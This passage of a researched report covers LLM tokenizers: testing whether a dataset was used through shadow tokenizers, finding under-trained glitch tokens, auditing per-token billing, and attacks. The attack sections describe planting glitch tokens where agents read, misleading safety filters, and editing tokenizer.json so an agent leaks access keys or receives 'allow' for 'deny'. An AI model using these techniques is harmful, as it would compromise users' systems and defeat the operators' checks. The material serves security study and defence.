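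The investigator then measures how far the target's remaining tokens overlap with those of each shadow tokenizer, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two sets share divided by the number in either. Suppose the target has 40 tokens left. A shadow tokenizer trained with the site has 25, of which 15 are also in the target, so the index is 15/50, or 0.30. Another, trained without the site, has 20 left and shares two, which gives 2/58, or about 0.03. The final score is

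½ + ½ × (average index with the site) − ½ × (average index without it)

which is about 0.63 in this example. A score of 0.5 would mean that the target resembles both groups equally. The investigator calls the site a member if its score is above a chosen threshold.

Frequency Estimation, their second test, needs only one shadow tokenizer. It looks for a single token that could hardly have entered the vocabulary without the site. Each token's score is the product of two numbers:

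(share of the token's known uses that come from the site) × (−log of the token's frequency in the target's training text)

The investigator can get the first number by counting in sample data. The second is larger for rarer tokens, but the investigator can't calculate it directly because the training text is secret. Tong and colleagues estimate it from the token's place in the merge order, using a curve fitted on the shadow tokenizer. With the values they report for a vocabulary of 200,000, a token at position 150,000 gets nearly twice the weight of one at position 10,000. The site's score is the score of its highest-scoring token.

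Merge order is therefore still useful here, but only as a rough gauge of how rare each token is.

### How well they work

Vocabulary Overlap reached an AUC of 0.693 against the smallest vocabulary and 0.771 against the largest. The AUC of Frequency Estimation rose from 0.610 to 0.740. Both methods improve with vocabulary size because a larger vocabulary has room for rarer strings. Developers have been moving to larger vocabularies.

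An AUC of 0.771 is far from proof, but it is an average over sites that differ widely. Some have strings that hardly anyone else uses and are easy to identify, while others contain only ordinary English and leave no trace. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is therefore a more useful measure. It is the share of members that a test catches when its threshold is strict enough to wrongly flag only one non-member in a hundred. Vocabulary Overlap's rate was 26.8% against the smallest vocabulary and 34.6% against the largest.

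Larger sites are easier to detect. The table gives the results for the vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

| Pages on the site | Vocabulary Overlap: AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Frequency Estimation: AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 400 | 0.747 | 29.2% | 0.729 | 25.8% |
| 400 to 799 | 0.808 | 43.7% | 0.774 | 32.8% |
| 800 to 1,199 | 0.882 | 62.5% | 0.843 | 53.8% |

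The last row is based on few sites. The shares of members caught in this group are multiples of 1.25% at all five vocabulary sizes, so the group probably had about 80 members. If it had about as many non-members, 1% of them is less than one site, so the threshold depends on the highest-scoring non-member. The trend is credible because it holds for both tests and nearly every vocabulary size, but 62.5% could easily be off by ten points.

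The same caution applies to their strictest reported result, that both tests still identify nearly 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. With about 2,070 non-members, a rate that low means there were no false positives. That is impressive, but it is compatible with a real false positive rate of about 0.15%, fifteen times the stated one.

Computing time is not a serious obstacle for auditors or attackers. Training 96 shadow tokenizers took a little over two hours, and checking all 4,133 sites against the largest vocabulary took another three and a half hours. The same check took 26 minutes with Frequency Estimation.

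### Rare tokens as evidence

In October 2026, Jain and colleagues explained why these tests work and proposed a better score. They start from a simplified model of BPE in which a string becomes a token if its frequency in the training text reaches a threshold θ. If the developer didn't use the dataset, the token exists only when B ≥ θ, where B is the string's frequency in the rest of the text. If the developer did use it, the token exists when B + f ≥ θ, where f is the string's frequency in the dataset.

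The investigator doesn't know B, but can estimate how likely the token is in each case. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then gives the best possible test for any chosen false positive rate. For each string in the dataset, the investigator divides the probability of what the vocabulary shows (token present or absent) if the developer used the dataset by its probability if the developer didn't. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

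Λ = Σ log [ P(observation | used) / P(observation | not used) ]

Suppose a rare string becomes a token 60% of the time with the dataset and 2% of the time without it. Finding the token multiplies the odds that the dataset was used by 30, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.4. If two such strings are tokens and a third is not, the combined factor is about 370. Finding a common word that becomes a token 100% of the time with the dataset and 99.9% of the time without it raises the odds by only 0.1%, so it barely changes the result.

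The calculation treats tokens as independent, but they aren't. BPE builds a long string piece by piece, so one unusual name can leave several nested tokens that together amount to one piece of evidence. Tokens also compete for a limited number of places in the vocabulary. Jain and colleagues acknowledge both points and present the model as an explanation rather than an exact account of BPE.

Merge order failed to reveal whether a single site was used because one site has little effect on it. A site matters when it makes a rare string common enough to become a token, and the investigator can already see that from the token's presence in the vocabulary. The order of the other tokens depends almost entirely on the rest of the text. This would no longer hold for a dataset large enough to rearrange many common merges, such as a whole language.

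Their practical score, RTAM-Fusion, approximates the ideal test. The investigator encodes the dataset with the target tokenizer and measures what fraction of the resulting tokens are rare, meaning they appear in at most one of the shadow vocabularies. Two other measures are the average rarity of the dataset's tokens and the rarity of its single rarest token. Because some sites use more unusual language than others, the investigator subtracts the values that the same site gets with shadow tokenizers trained without it. The final score is a weighted sum of the three measures, with the most weight on the first.

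Jain and colleagues used between 8 and 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. They tested the score on the same kind of data, 4,133 sites from C4, half of which were used in training.

| Vocabulary size | AUC: rare-token score | AUC: Vocabulary Overlap | Members caught at 1% false positives: rare-token score | Members caught at 1% false positives: Vocabulary Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
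| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

The new score ranks sites better than Vocabulary Overlap at every vocabulary size, but at 1% false positives it catches fewer members for the three smaller vocabularies and only slightly more for the larger two. Jain and colleagues explain that the surest accusations depend on nearly unique tokens, and small vocabularies have few of them. The comparison is also indirect, because they took the Vocabulary Overlap figures from Tong and colleagues' paper and reran only the compression test, where their AUC differed from the published one by 0.008. Differences in set-up might explain a gap of two points in the share of members caught, but not a gap of 0.10 in AUC.

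They also searched for signals that don't depend on rare tokens, using ideas from topology and percolation theory. Only one, a measure of which tokens occur together, was really different. It had an AUC of 0.574 by itself and added 0.008 to the combined score.

### How often a positive result is right

The share of accusations that are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that the developer used. A false positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of accusations are correct. In the experiments, the base rate was half because the researchers put half the sites into training. It may be much lower for an investigator who checks a long list of sites.

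The next table applies the 34.6% result to 10,000 candidate sites.

| Share really used | Members correctly flagged | Non-members wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged site is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,730 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 97% |
| 5% | 173 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 65% |
| 1% | 35 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 26% |

At a base rate of 1%, nearly three in four accusations are wrong. Using the improved score, which detects 36.8% of members instead of 34.6%, only raises the share of correct accusations from 26% to 27%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. If the tests catch 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, 91% of flagged sites would be members even at a base rate of 1%. If the false positive rate is actually 0.15%, which the experiment can't rule out, only about 40% would be.

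A negative result is weak evidence at any base rate, because the test misses about two-thirds of members. When half the candidates are members, a site the test doesn't flag still has a 40% chance of being one.

### From the experiment to a real tokenizer

These error rates come from tokenizers that the researchers trained themselves. Neither group could check its test on a commercial tokenizer, because developers don't publish the list of sites they used. Tong and colleagues compared the first 120,000 tokens of several commercial vocabularies and found large differences. The most similar pair, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, had a Jaccard index of only 0.385. They take this as a sign that commercial vocabularies have distinctive tokens too, but the support is weak because different mixes of languages and code would produce large differences even if no particular site affected the vocabulary.

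The investigator in these experiments also had better information than an outsider would have. The shadow tokenizers drew on the same 4,133 sites as the target, so their training data shared much of the same text. Tong and colleagues relaxed this condition once, by training the target on the Pile and taking the comparison data from C4. Vocabulary Overlap's AUC hardly changed, at 0.757, but the share of members caught at 1% false positives fell from 34.6% to 21%. At that detection rate, if 5% of the sites tested were members, only slightly more than half of the flagged sites would be members.

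An outsider may not know how the tokenizer was trained. The published files show the splitting rules and the vocabulary size, but not how the developer filtered the text or whether it removed repeated passages. Removing them would eliminate many distinctive strings. Llama 3 reuses OpenAI's merges, so a positive result based on those tokens would point to text that OpenAI used, not text that Meta used.

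The amount of training text is probably the most serious difference. The target tokenizers learned from about 840,000 pages, and commercial tokenizers may learn from many more. Because a vocabulary has a fixed size, a string needs roughly ten times as many uses to enter it when there is ten times as much text. A site of 400 pages can't supply that many, although Davidjl123's more than 160,000 posts could. Neither paper varied the total amount of text, and detection rates for ordinary websites would probably be lower for a tokenizer trained on much more of it. Larger vocabularies have the opposite effect, but they have grown only from about 100,000 to 260,000 tokens in recent years.

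Nearly all the evidence concerns English websites. Tong and colleagues found similar results for tokenizers built with a method other than BPE, but nobody has tested books, private records or languages other than English. A positive result would show only that the dataset was in the tokenizer's training text, which can differ from the text used to train the model.

### What it is worth to a copyright owner

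A copyright owner usually has one dataset in mind and some reason to suspect that a developer used it, so the base rate may be fairly high. For a large news archive that any web crawler can reach, it might be 50%. A positive result would then be strong evidence if the laboratory error rates held, but that is difficult to show.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that, to convince a court, the owner of a work must show that the test would rarely flag a developer who had not used it. This requires knowing how the same system would have turned out without the work. For a large model, nobody outside the company can find this out, because the training data is secret and retraining costs too much. Shadow tokenizers avoid the cost, but the data is still secret, so the owner has to guess what else was in it,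 and the developer can answer that the guess was wrong.

Publishing a work also changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues' argument implies that the invented names in a popular novel also appear in reviews, on fan sites and in encyclopedias. A developer who trained a tokenizer on those pages but not on the novel could still get a token for the hero's name. Shadow tokenizers would account for this only if their training text included enough of the same pages.

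A developer could also argue that the test is unreliable on similar material. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests on models often mistake texts that closely resemble training data for the training data itself, and they describe how an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court. Tokenizer tests may have the same weakness, because two forums about the same game share most of their unusual words. The overall false positive rate wouldn't show this, because most of the 4,133 sites don't closely resemble one another.

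An owner can get much better evidence by planting a made-up string in the data beforehand. Tong and colleagues put a five-letter string into one document 40 times, and both of their tests then identified the document every time. Zhang, Das and colleagues show that a random string also solves the problem of proof. If the owner picks the string at random from a large set, the false positive rate follows from the size of the set, with no assumptions about the rest of the training data. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can contain at most that many of them, so the chance that a randomly chosen one is there by accident is less than one in a million.

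The owner has to plant the string before the developer collects the text, so this method can't help with works that are already online. Forty repetitions would probably be too few for a commercial tokenizer, and a filter for repeated text might remove them. If someone else copied the page, the string would show that the text reached the developer, but not how.

For existing works, a positive result is a reason to investigate further and ask the developer for records. The test also requires a published tokenizer. Tong and colleagues cite Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published a tokenizer for current Claude models.

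### What it is worth to a regulator or an attacker

A privacy regulator is more likely to check many sites at once, with a low base rate. In the example with 10,000 candidates and 100 members, the test flags 134 sites. Investigating those is far less work than investigating all 10,000, and if the regulator can inspect the developer's records, the 99 false alarms take time to investigate but harm nobody. But the test would miss the other 65 members, so a regulator couldn't use it to certify that a developer had used none of the sites on a forbidden list.

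Testing the vocabulary for signs of a dataset is also a poor way to protect individuals. Tong and colleagues present "davidjl" as a case of privacy infringement, but few people's names appear in public 160,000 times. The name of someone with a few dozen forum posts will almost never become a token, even if the developer used all of those posts. A regulator can check a vocabulary for personal names by reading it, without any statistics.

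An attacker can tolerate more errors from the test than a claimant in court can. A rival who wants to know which specialist collections a developer used could test a few dozen and treat the positive results as leads. Someone who hopes to make a model repeat its training data could use the test to choose which datasets to try first, although neither paper tried this.

The attacker needs a copy of the dataset, because all of these tests involve counting strings in it. This makes the tests hard to use against confidential material such as medical records or a company's internal documents. An attacker who already has the records learns only that a developer had them too, though that may still be useful for blackmail or a lawsuit. The greater danger to confidential text is that a project name or an internal code could become its own token, which anyone could find by reading the published vocabulary.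 Developers can remove such tokens before release, and both papers tested defences of this kind, with limited success.

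## Faulty tokens and tampering

A rare string with its own token can reveal a training dataset and also make the finished model malfunction. Willison's post about " davidjl" collected examples of GPT-4 behaving strangely when a prompt contained that string. This probably happened because the username was common in the tokenizer's training text but rare or absent in the model's, so the model never learned what the token stood for. Researchers call such a token an under-trained token or a glitch token.

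### How a token ends up untrained

Each token has a row in the model's table of learned values. The row starts out random, and training adjusts it when the token appears in the text. Suppose a developer trains the tokenizer on a forum archive and then leaves the archive out of the model's training data. The forum's usernames keep their token IDs, but their rows never acquire useful values, so when a user types one of those names, the model receives meaningless numbers.

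In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched 24 open-weight models for such tokens. Two of them show how much the mismatch matters. The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both the tokenizer and the model on the Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 faulty tokens among 993 suspects. OLMo v1.7 had 178 faulty tokens with the same tokenizer, but its developers trained the model on other data.

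Some faulty tokens are by-products of BPE, which keeps every intermediate piece it builds. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" only because BPE built it as a step towards the username " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter string hardly ever appears alone. Other faulty tokens come from a single document in the tokenizer's training text. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published that text, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd tokens to their origin. One document repeated a long string of placeholder Latin, and another listed word-game solutions by dialect, which put Swiss German words into the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them, and attributed this to large code repositories that repeat the same names many times.

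### How to find them

Some checks need only the tokenizer's files. An investigator can turn each token into text and encode that text again. If the result is a different token, no text can produce the original one. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 emoji tokens of this kind in Cohere's Command R models. Such tokens waste space but are fairly harmless, since no user can trigger them by typing. The investigator can also look for long tokens contained in even longer ones. The shorter tokens are probably leftover fragments, like " TheNitrome". This check can only identify candidates, because the vocabulary doesn't record what text the model was later trained on.

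The model's weights are much better evidence. Many developers use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. A row that training never adjusts therefore shrinks towards zero. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) gives its length after T steps as

‖e(T)‖ = ‖e(0)‖ × Π (1 − ηₜλ)

where e(0) is the row at the start, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ is the strength of the decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, a row keeps about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps. The paper checked this on OLMoE, a model with public training data. None of the 251 tokens with near-zero rows occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens, while every token that did occur had a clearly longer row.

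This test fails if the developer exempts the table from weight decay, as the OLMo team did for some versions. It also fails for models that use one table for both reading and writing. Those models compare every row with the correct next token at each step, so even the rows of unseen tokens keep changing. But training pushes all the unseen tokens in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure how far each row's direction is from that average:

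distance = 1 − (row · average) / (‖row‖ ‖average‖)

A distance near zero marks a suspect.

The last step requires the ability to run the model, but not access to its weights. Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and confirmed a token as faulty if the model always gave it less than a 1% chance of coming next. This usually confirmed 5% to 50% of these tokens as faulty, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. When they tested every token in OLMo v1.7, 92% of the faulty ones were in the most suspicious 2%.

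The weight test still works on current models. Thirteen of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so they should not appear in any model's training data. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined the upper half of the byte values in four models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Exactly those thirteen bytes had exceptionally short rows.

### What they do to the output

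The simplest symptom of a faulty token is that the model can't repeat it. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama 2 chat model to repeat "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files", and it answered "hello world". *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports similar failures in DeepSeek-V3-0324, a far larger model, which repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and gave the length of "Kapunoang" as three characters.

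Ordinary text can trigger the fault too. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fortawesome", a name that appears in web code. A model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but mistook "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. They also tested five models on questions, copying and code completion with 2,000 faulty tokens each. The average accuracy was 45%.

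A user who types a faulty token into a chat mostly gets a bad answer. The risk is greater when a model works as an agent and reads web pages or databases that other people can edit, because someone could plant the token there to disrupt the model. A known tokenizer can also help an attacker craft inputs that safety filters misclassify.

### How common they are

Estimates of the number of faulty tokens depend heavily on the test. For the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 32,000 tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 faulty ones. Wu and colleagues tested the chat version and counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it under all three of their prompts. They found 532 among the 2,000 tokens they considered most likely to be faulty. Fan and colleagues used a single prompt on the entire vocabulary and found 4,743.

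Wu and colleagues' higher count is partly due to a better search. They look for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, using gradients that only someone with the weights can compute, whereas Land and Bartolo measure rows. By the same three-prompt standard, Land and Bartolo's method found 186 faulty tokens in that model. The gap was much smaller on average over ten models, with 980 for Wu and colleagues' method and 886 for Land and Bartolo's, and on Qwen2.5 the older method did slightly better. Short rows are a good sign of a faulty token, but some faulty tokens don't have them.

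Tang and colleagues count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Their figures for current models are 11.9% of the vocabulary for Qwen3.8-27B, 13.2% for GLM-4.7 and 13.8% for the larger of two Gemma 4 models. A model doesn't see the letters inside a token, so it can fail to spell one that it otherwise understands. The percentages therefore can't be compared with Land and Bartolo's 0.1% to 1%, and they don't show that the problem has grown.

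The same tests show that the vocabulary alone is little help in predicting which tokens a model will fail on. The Llama 3.1 models share one tokenizer, but the 8-billion-parameter version failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version failed on 15,878. Someone with only the tokenizer files could not have predicted which 6,000 or so tokens the larger model would handle better.

The evidence for the newest closed models is thin. Tang and colleagues name GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but for GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition. For Claude they cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post about an unfinished prompt rather than a faulty token. Its author thinks Claude simply continued the prompt.

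### Whom a published vocabulary helps

A closed model's published vocabulary gives an attacker a finite list of strings to try. Land and Bartolo picked out probable fragments from Anthropic's tokenizer for Claude 2, and Claude 2.1 mishandled some of them. Claude 3, which has a different tokenizer, did not mishandle any.

Faulty tokens in a closed model are easier to find if an open-weight model shares its tokenizer. Llama 3 and Qwen both extend OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could find suspect tokens in the weights of open models and test them on closed ones. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens. OpenAI has since released the weights of gpt-oss, so an attacker can look for suspect tokens there and test them on the closed models that share its vocabulary.

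Keeping the vocabulary secret makes faulty tokens harder to find, but not impossible. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recovered tokens from GPT-2, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", by querying it. The researchers stated a fact at the start of a prompt, then repeated a string enough times to fill three-quarters of the model's context window if the string was one token. If it was two tokens, the prompt overflowed and the model could no longer recall the fact. Checking one suspicious string takes a single long query, but recovering a modern vocabulary of 200,000 tokens by trying every pair would take billions.

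Outsiders have found tokenizer faults that developers missed, although a developer has the weights and can run every test for faulty tokens without publishing anything. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that such tokens are seldom identified. Google fixed the way Gemma handled HTML tags after Land and Bartolo reported a problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues reported faulty tokens to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic (*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, 2026).

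Users of open-weight models can also repair faulty tokens themselves. Deleting the merge that creates a faulty token can break other tokens that depend on that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing "rastructure" also breaks up "Infrastructure". Deleting all such merges fixed 41% of the faulty tokens but damaged 6.5% of the normal ones, which left the model with more faulty tokens than before. *GlitchPatch* keeps the merges and replaces the ID of each faulty token with the IDs of smaller pieces that the model handles well. It fixed 85% of faulty tokens on average across ten models and damaged no normal ones. Customers of closed models can't do this because the provider's servers convert the text to tokens, but they can screen for faulty strings if they have a list of them.

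Publishing a tokenizer therefore helps both attackers and defenders find faulty tokens. It probably helps defenders more, because they need a nearly complete list, while an attacker needs only one string that works and can find it by trial and error.

### Changing one string in the file

An attacker who can edit the tokenizer's files doesn't need to find a faulty token. A downloaded model usually comes with its vocabulary in a plain-text file named tokenizer.json. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) showed that changing one string in this file gives an attacker control over part of the model's output. The weights stay intact and the model still outputs the right token ID, but the software looks up that ID in the altered file and prints the attacker's text.

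This is most dangerous for agents, because other programs act on their output. In Divyanshu's demonstrations on Microsoft's Phi-4, one edit routed web addresses through another server, and another replaced a harmless command with a destructive one. A third made the agent send out the machine's access keys whenever it used a tool. The method works with three common file formats. The edits also survive further training, because developers who adapt a model normally keep its vocabulary.

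Tampering can also change the input a model receives. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes an edit that gives the word "deny" the token ID of "allow". If a user then types an instruction to deny all unauthorized users, the model receives an instruction to allow them. Logs that contain only text may look normal, so NVIDIA recommends recording the tokens too.

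### Corrupting the merge list

Changing the merges keeps every token's meaning but splits text in ways the model rarely saw in training. Sawada and Goyal tested how much damage this does, partly to see what a malicious insider could achieve. They gave Qwen-2-7B the same tasks with its normal tokenizer and with corrupted ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. The translation column gives a standard quality score. For open-ended text, the model continued the openings of 5,899 scientific papers, and the score measures how closely its continuations resembled human writing, where 1 is best.

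| Tokenizer | MMLU | Czech to English | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| Merges shuffled | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| 149,802 merges deleted | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.170 |
| Single characters only | 0.624 | 0.520 | 0.399 |

Shuffling the merges ruined the open-ended text but lowered the MMLU score by only four points. Sawada and Goyal think that multiple-choice answers are too short for the damage to show. A company that checks a downloaded model with a multiple-choice test could therefore miss a badly corrupted tokenizer. The company would probably notice soon afterwards, because the longer outputs had obvious defects such as spaces between the letters of a word.

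Under milder damage, the model's scores began to fall only after about 70,000 random deletions, nearly half of the list. These results come from one model and one random shuffle, so the exact numbers may not hold for others. An insider could sabotage a model this way, but changing one string is harder to notice and more useful to a thief.

### Write access and checksums

All of these edits require write access to the copy of the tokenizer that the model uses. NVIDIA's examples of where an attacker could make them are the online repository, the folder where a user's machine stores downloads, and the process that packages the software. Publishing the file lets strangers read it but not change the developer's copy, and keeping it secret doesn't stop employees or intruders from editing it on the developer's servers.

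Publication gives an attacker time to prepare. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, points out that attackers can test many edits on their own copy of an open model before choosing one. But anyone who can edit the file can also read it, so keeping it secret only delays them.

An attacker can also upload an altered copy under a similar name instead of breaking in. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of an OpenAI release. The fake had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. It contained ordinary malware, but a tampered tokenizer could spread in the same way. Users of open-weight models are at risk because they run the files they download. If a closed developer publishes only its tokenizer, a tampered copy can give customers wrong token counts, but the model on the developer's servers still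 uses the original.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets users detect tampering, because changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the developer publishes the correct checksum, users can compare it with the checksum of their own copy. A public reference copy also lets them see what changed. The published checksum must come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, or the attacker can replace it along with the file.

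A digital signature solves that problem by tying the list of checksums to the developer's identity. *BadEngram* (2026) includes a program that checks a signed list before loading a model, and the program accepted the original files and rejected a version with six altered components. Signing doesn't detect files that were already malicious when the developer signed them, or protect against an attacker who takes over the signing system. The check also misses changes made after it runs, so NVIDIA recommends repeating it while the model is in use. Holmes wrote in May 2026 that no public scanner could recognise a tampered tokenizer, but that tools for signing and checking entire models were ready and too few developers used them.

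| Attack | Access needed | How publication helps the attacker | How publication helps the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a faulty token | Sending text to the model, or placing it where an agent will read it | Provides a list of strings to try | Lets outsiders report faults and customers screen inputs |
| Misleading a safety filter | Sending text to the model | Makes preparation easier | Lets outside testers look for the same weakness |
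| Changing a string or the merges | Write access to the copy in use | Saves preparation time | Provides a reference copy and checksum |
| Uploading an altered copy | An account on a hosting site | Provides files to alter, if users run the model themselves | Lets users check the copy against a signed original |

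## What customers and auditors can check

Users can compare a published tokenizer with their own copy to detect tampering. They can also use the published tokenizer, or sometimes only the token counts a provider reports, to answer questions about cost, origin and data quality. The table lists the minimum access each check requires.

| Question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Did the provider count my prompt correctly? | The full tokenizer |
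| Did it count the visible answer correctly? | The model's probabilities for each token |
| Did it count the hidden reasoning correctly? | Evidence that the provider doesn't control |
| Does my language cost more than English? | A token counter |
| Which model did a vendor build on? | Token counts for a lead, the weights or the vendor's word for an answer |
| Did the tokenizer's training text contain spam? | The vocabulary |

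### Recounting the prompt

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The input count is easier to check because the customer has the text and a tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time.

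The provider also adds tokens, such as the markers around each message. A customer can measure this overhead with a short request. If a greeting encodes to 5 tokens and the bill lists 12, the overhead is 7. A document that encodes to 3,000 tokens, sent in the same way, should appear on the bill as 3,007. If the bill lists 3,400, the customer can ask the provider about the extra 393 tokens.

Customers who recount tokens to check a bill need the tokenizer for the model they used. Willison maintains ttok, a program that counts the tokens in a file using OpenAI's library, and found in 2026 that it still used the GPT-4 tokenizer by default. A customer who relied on that default to check a GPT-6 bill could have found an error where there was none.

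Claude's customers have no official tokenizer to run, only Anthropic's online counter. They can compare its count with their bill, but both figures come from Anthropic, so this is not an independent check. The comparison still helps customers catch their own mistakes, such as software that accidentally sends the same document twice.

### What a counter showed about Opus 4.7

Outsiders can detect a change of tokenizer with only a token counter. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it said the new tokenizer would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input, depending on the content type. The price per token stayed the same. Willison ran several inputs through the token counter for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

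| Input | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7's system prompt (its standing instructions) | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 |
| 30-page PDF, mostly text | 56,482 | 60,934 | 1.08 |
| Large image | 1,578 | 4,744 | 3.01 |
| Small image | 310 | 314 | 1.01 |

The system prompt is above Anthropic's range. Customers therefore shouldn't budget from the range alone, though one text can't show that the range was wrong for typical inputs. A service that sent this prompt with 100,000 requests would have paid about $3,670 for it instead of $2,520, before any discounts.

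Opus 4.7 accepts images at a higher resolution than its predecessor, so the extra tokens for Willison's large image carried extra detail. His test with a small image showed that the price had not tripled for all images. It is harder to tell whether the extra text tokens also bring any benefit. Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, but a token counter can't test that. It also can't show which words now take more tokens, which a customer would need to know to shorten the prompt.

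### Why the answer is harder to recount

A customer can also run a published tokenizer on the model's answer, but the token count may differ from the bill even if the provider billed honestly. The model picks its output tokens one at a time and can sometimes spell a word with different tokens from the tokenizer's standard split.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "Damascus" as an example. A model might write it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer would see "Damascus" either way.

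The provider has a financial reason to do this. If r is the price per token and c is the cost of generating one, the profit on an answer is roughly

profit = r × (tokens reported) − c × (tokens generated)

The cost of generating an answer doesn't depend on how many tokens the provider reports, so each invented token adds r to the profit. Competition can make this worse. If several companies host the same open-weight model, one could charge 20% less per token while reporting 25% more tokens. It would earn as much per answer as an honest rival and attract more customers with its lower advertised price.

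A possible safeguard is to make the provider publish the probability that the model gave each token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which restricts the model's choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p. If a reported token isn't in that set, the model can't have produced it. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split of an output into tokens that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

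But a dishonest provider can overcharge without reporting the longest split. The researchers simulated one that reported a somewhat longer split whenever it passed the test and the true one otherwise. On 600 prompts to a small Llama model, it overcharged by up to 11.2% with p at 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. They ran the model at a temperature of 1.3, which makes its choices unusually random and uncommon splits more plausible. The method worked at temperatures above 1.0, which are common in creative writing, so 11.2% is closer to a worst case than to what a business customer should expect. These simulations aren't evidence that any real provider does this.

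The same paper proposes charging per character to remove the incentive to misreport tokens. It proves that if an answer's price is the sum of its token prices, then to prevent any gain from misreporting, the price must depend only on the answer's characters and not on how the provider splits them. To keep its average profit margin, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $25 per million tokens and four characters per token, that gives $6.25 per million characters. The margin would then vary between answers, because text made of long tokens is cheaper to generate per character.

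Customers could check such a bill with a word processor. They would no longer need a tokenizer to verify or predict the price of visible text, and closed developers would lose their usual reason for publishing one.

### An audit that uses the model's probabilities

When a provider charges by the token, an auditor with more access than a customer can check the output token count statistically. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for an auditor who can see the model's next-token probabilities.

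The auditor sends a prompt and receives an answer with a list of its tokens. From the probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported number. The difference, E, is the evidence from one answer. The auditor combines the evidence in a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

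new M = old M × (1 + λE)

The constant λ sets how much weight each answer gets. If the provider is honest, E is zero on average, so the score has no tendency to rise. If λ is also small enough to keep the score from going negative, an honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the auditor flags any provider whose score does.

For the small Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider adds two tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 14% with each answer and passes 20 after 23 answers. If it adds one token, the score passes 20 after 45 answers. These counts vary in real audits because E is noisy, but in the experiments the test detected the dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits for each of three models.

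The test can also use answers that customers saved earlier, so it may still catch a provider that changes its behavior after hearing of an audit. When someone other than the developer hosts an open-weight model, any auditor with the hardware can run their own copy and compute the probabilities, but the developer of a closed model has to give the auditor access to it.

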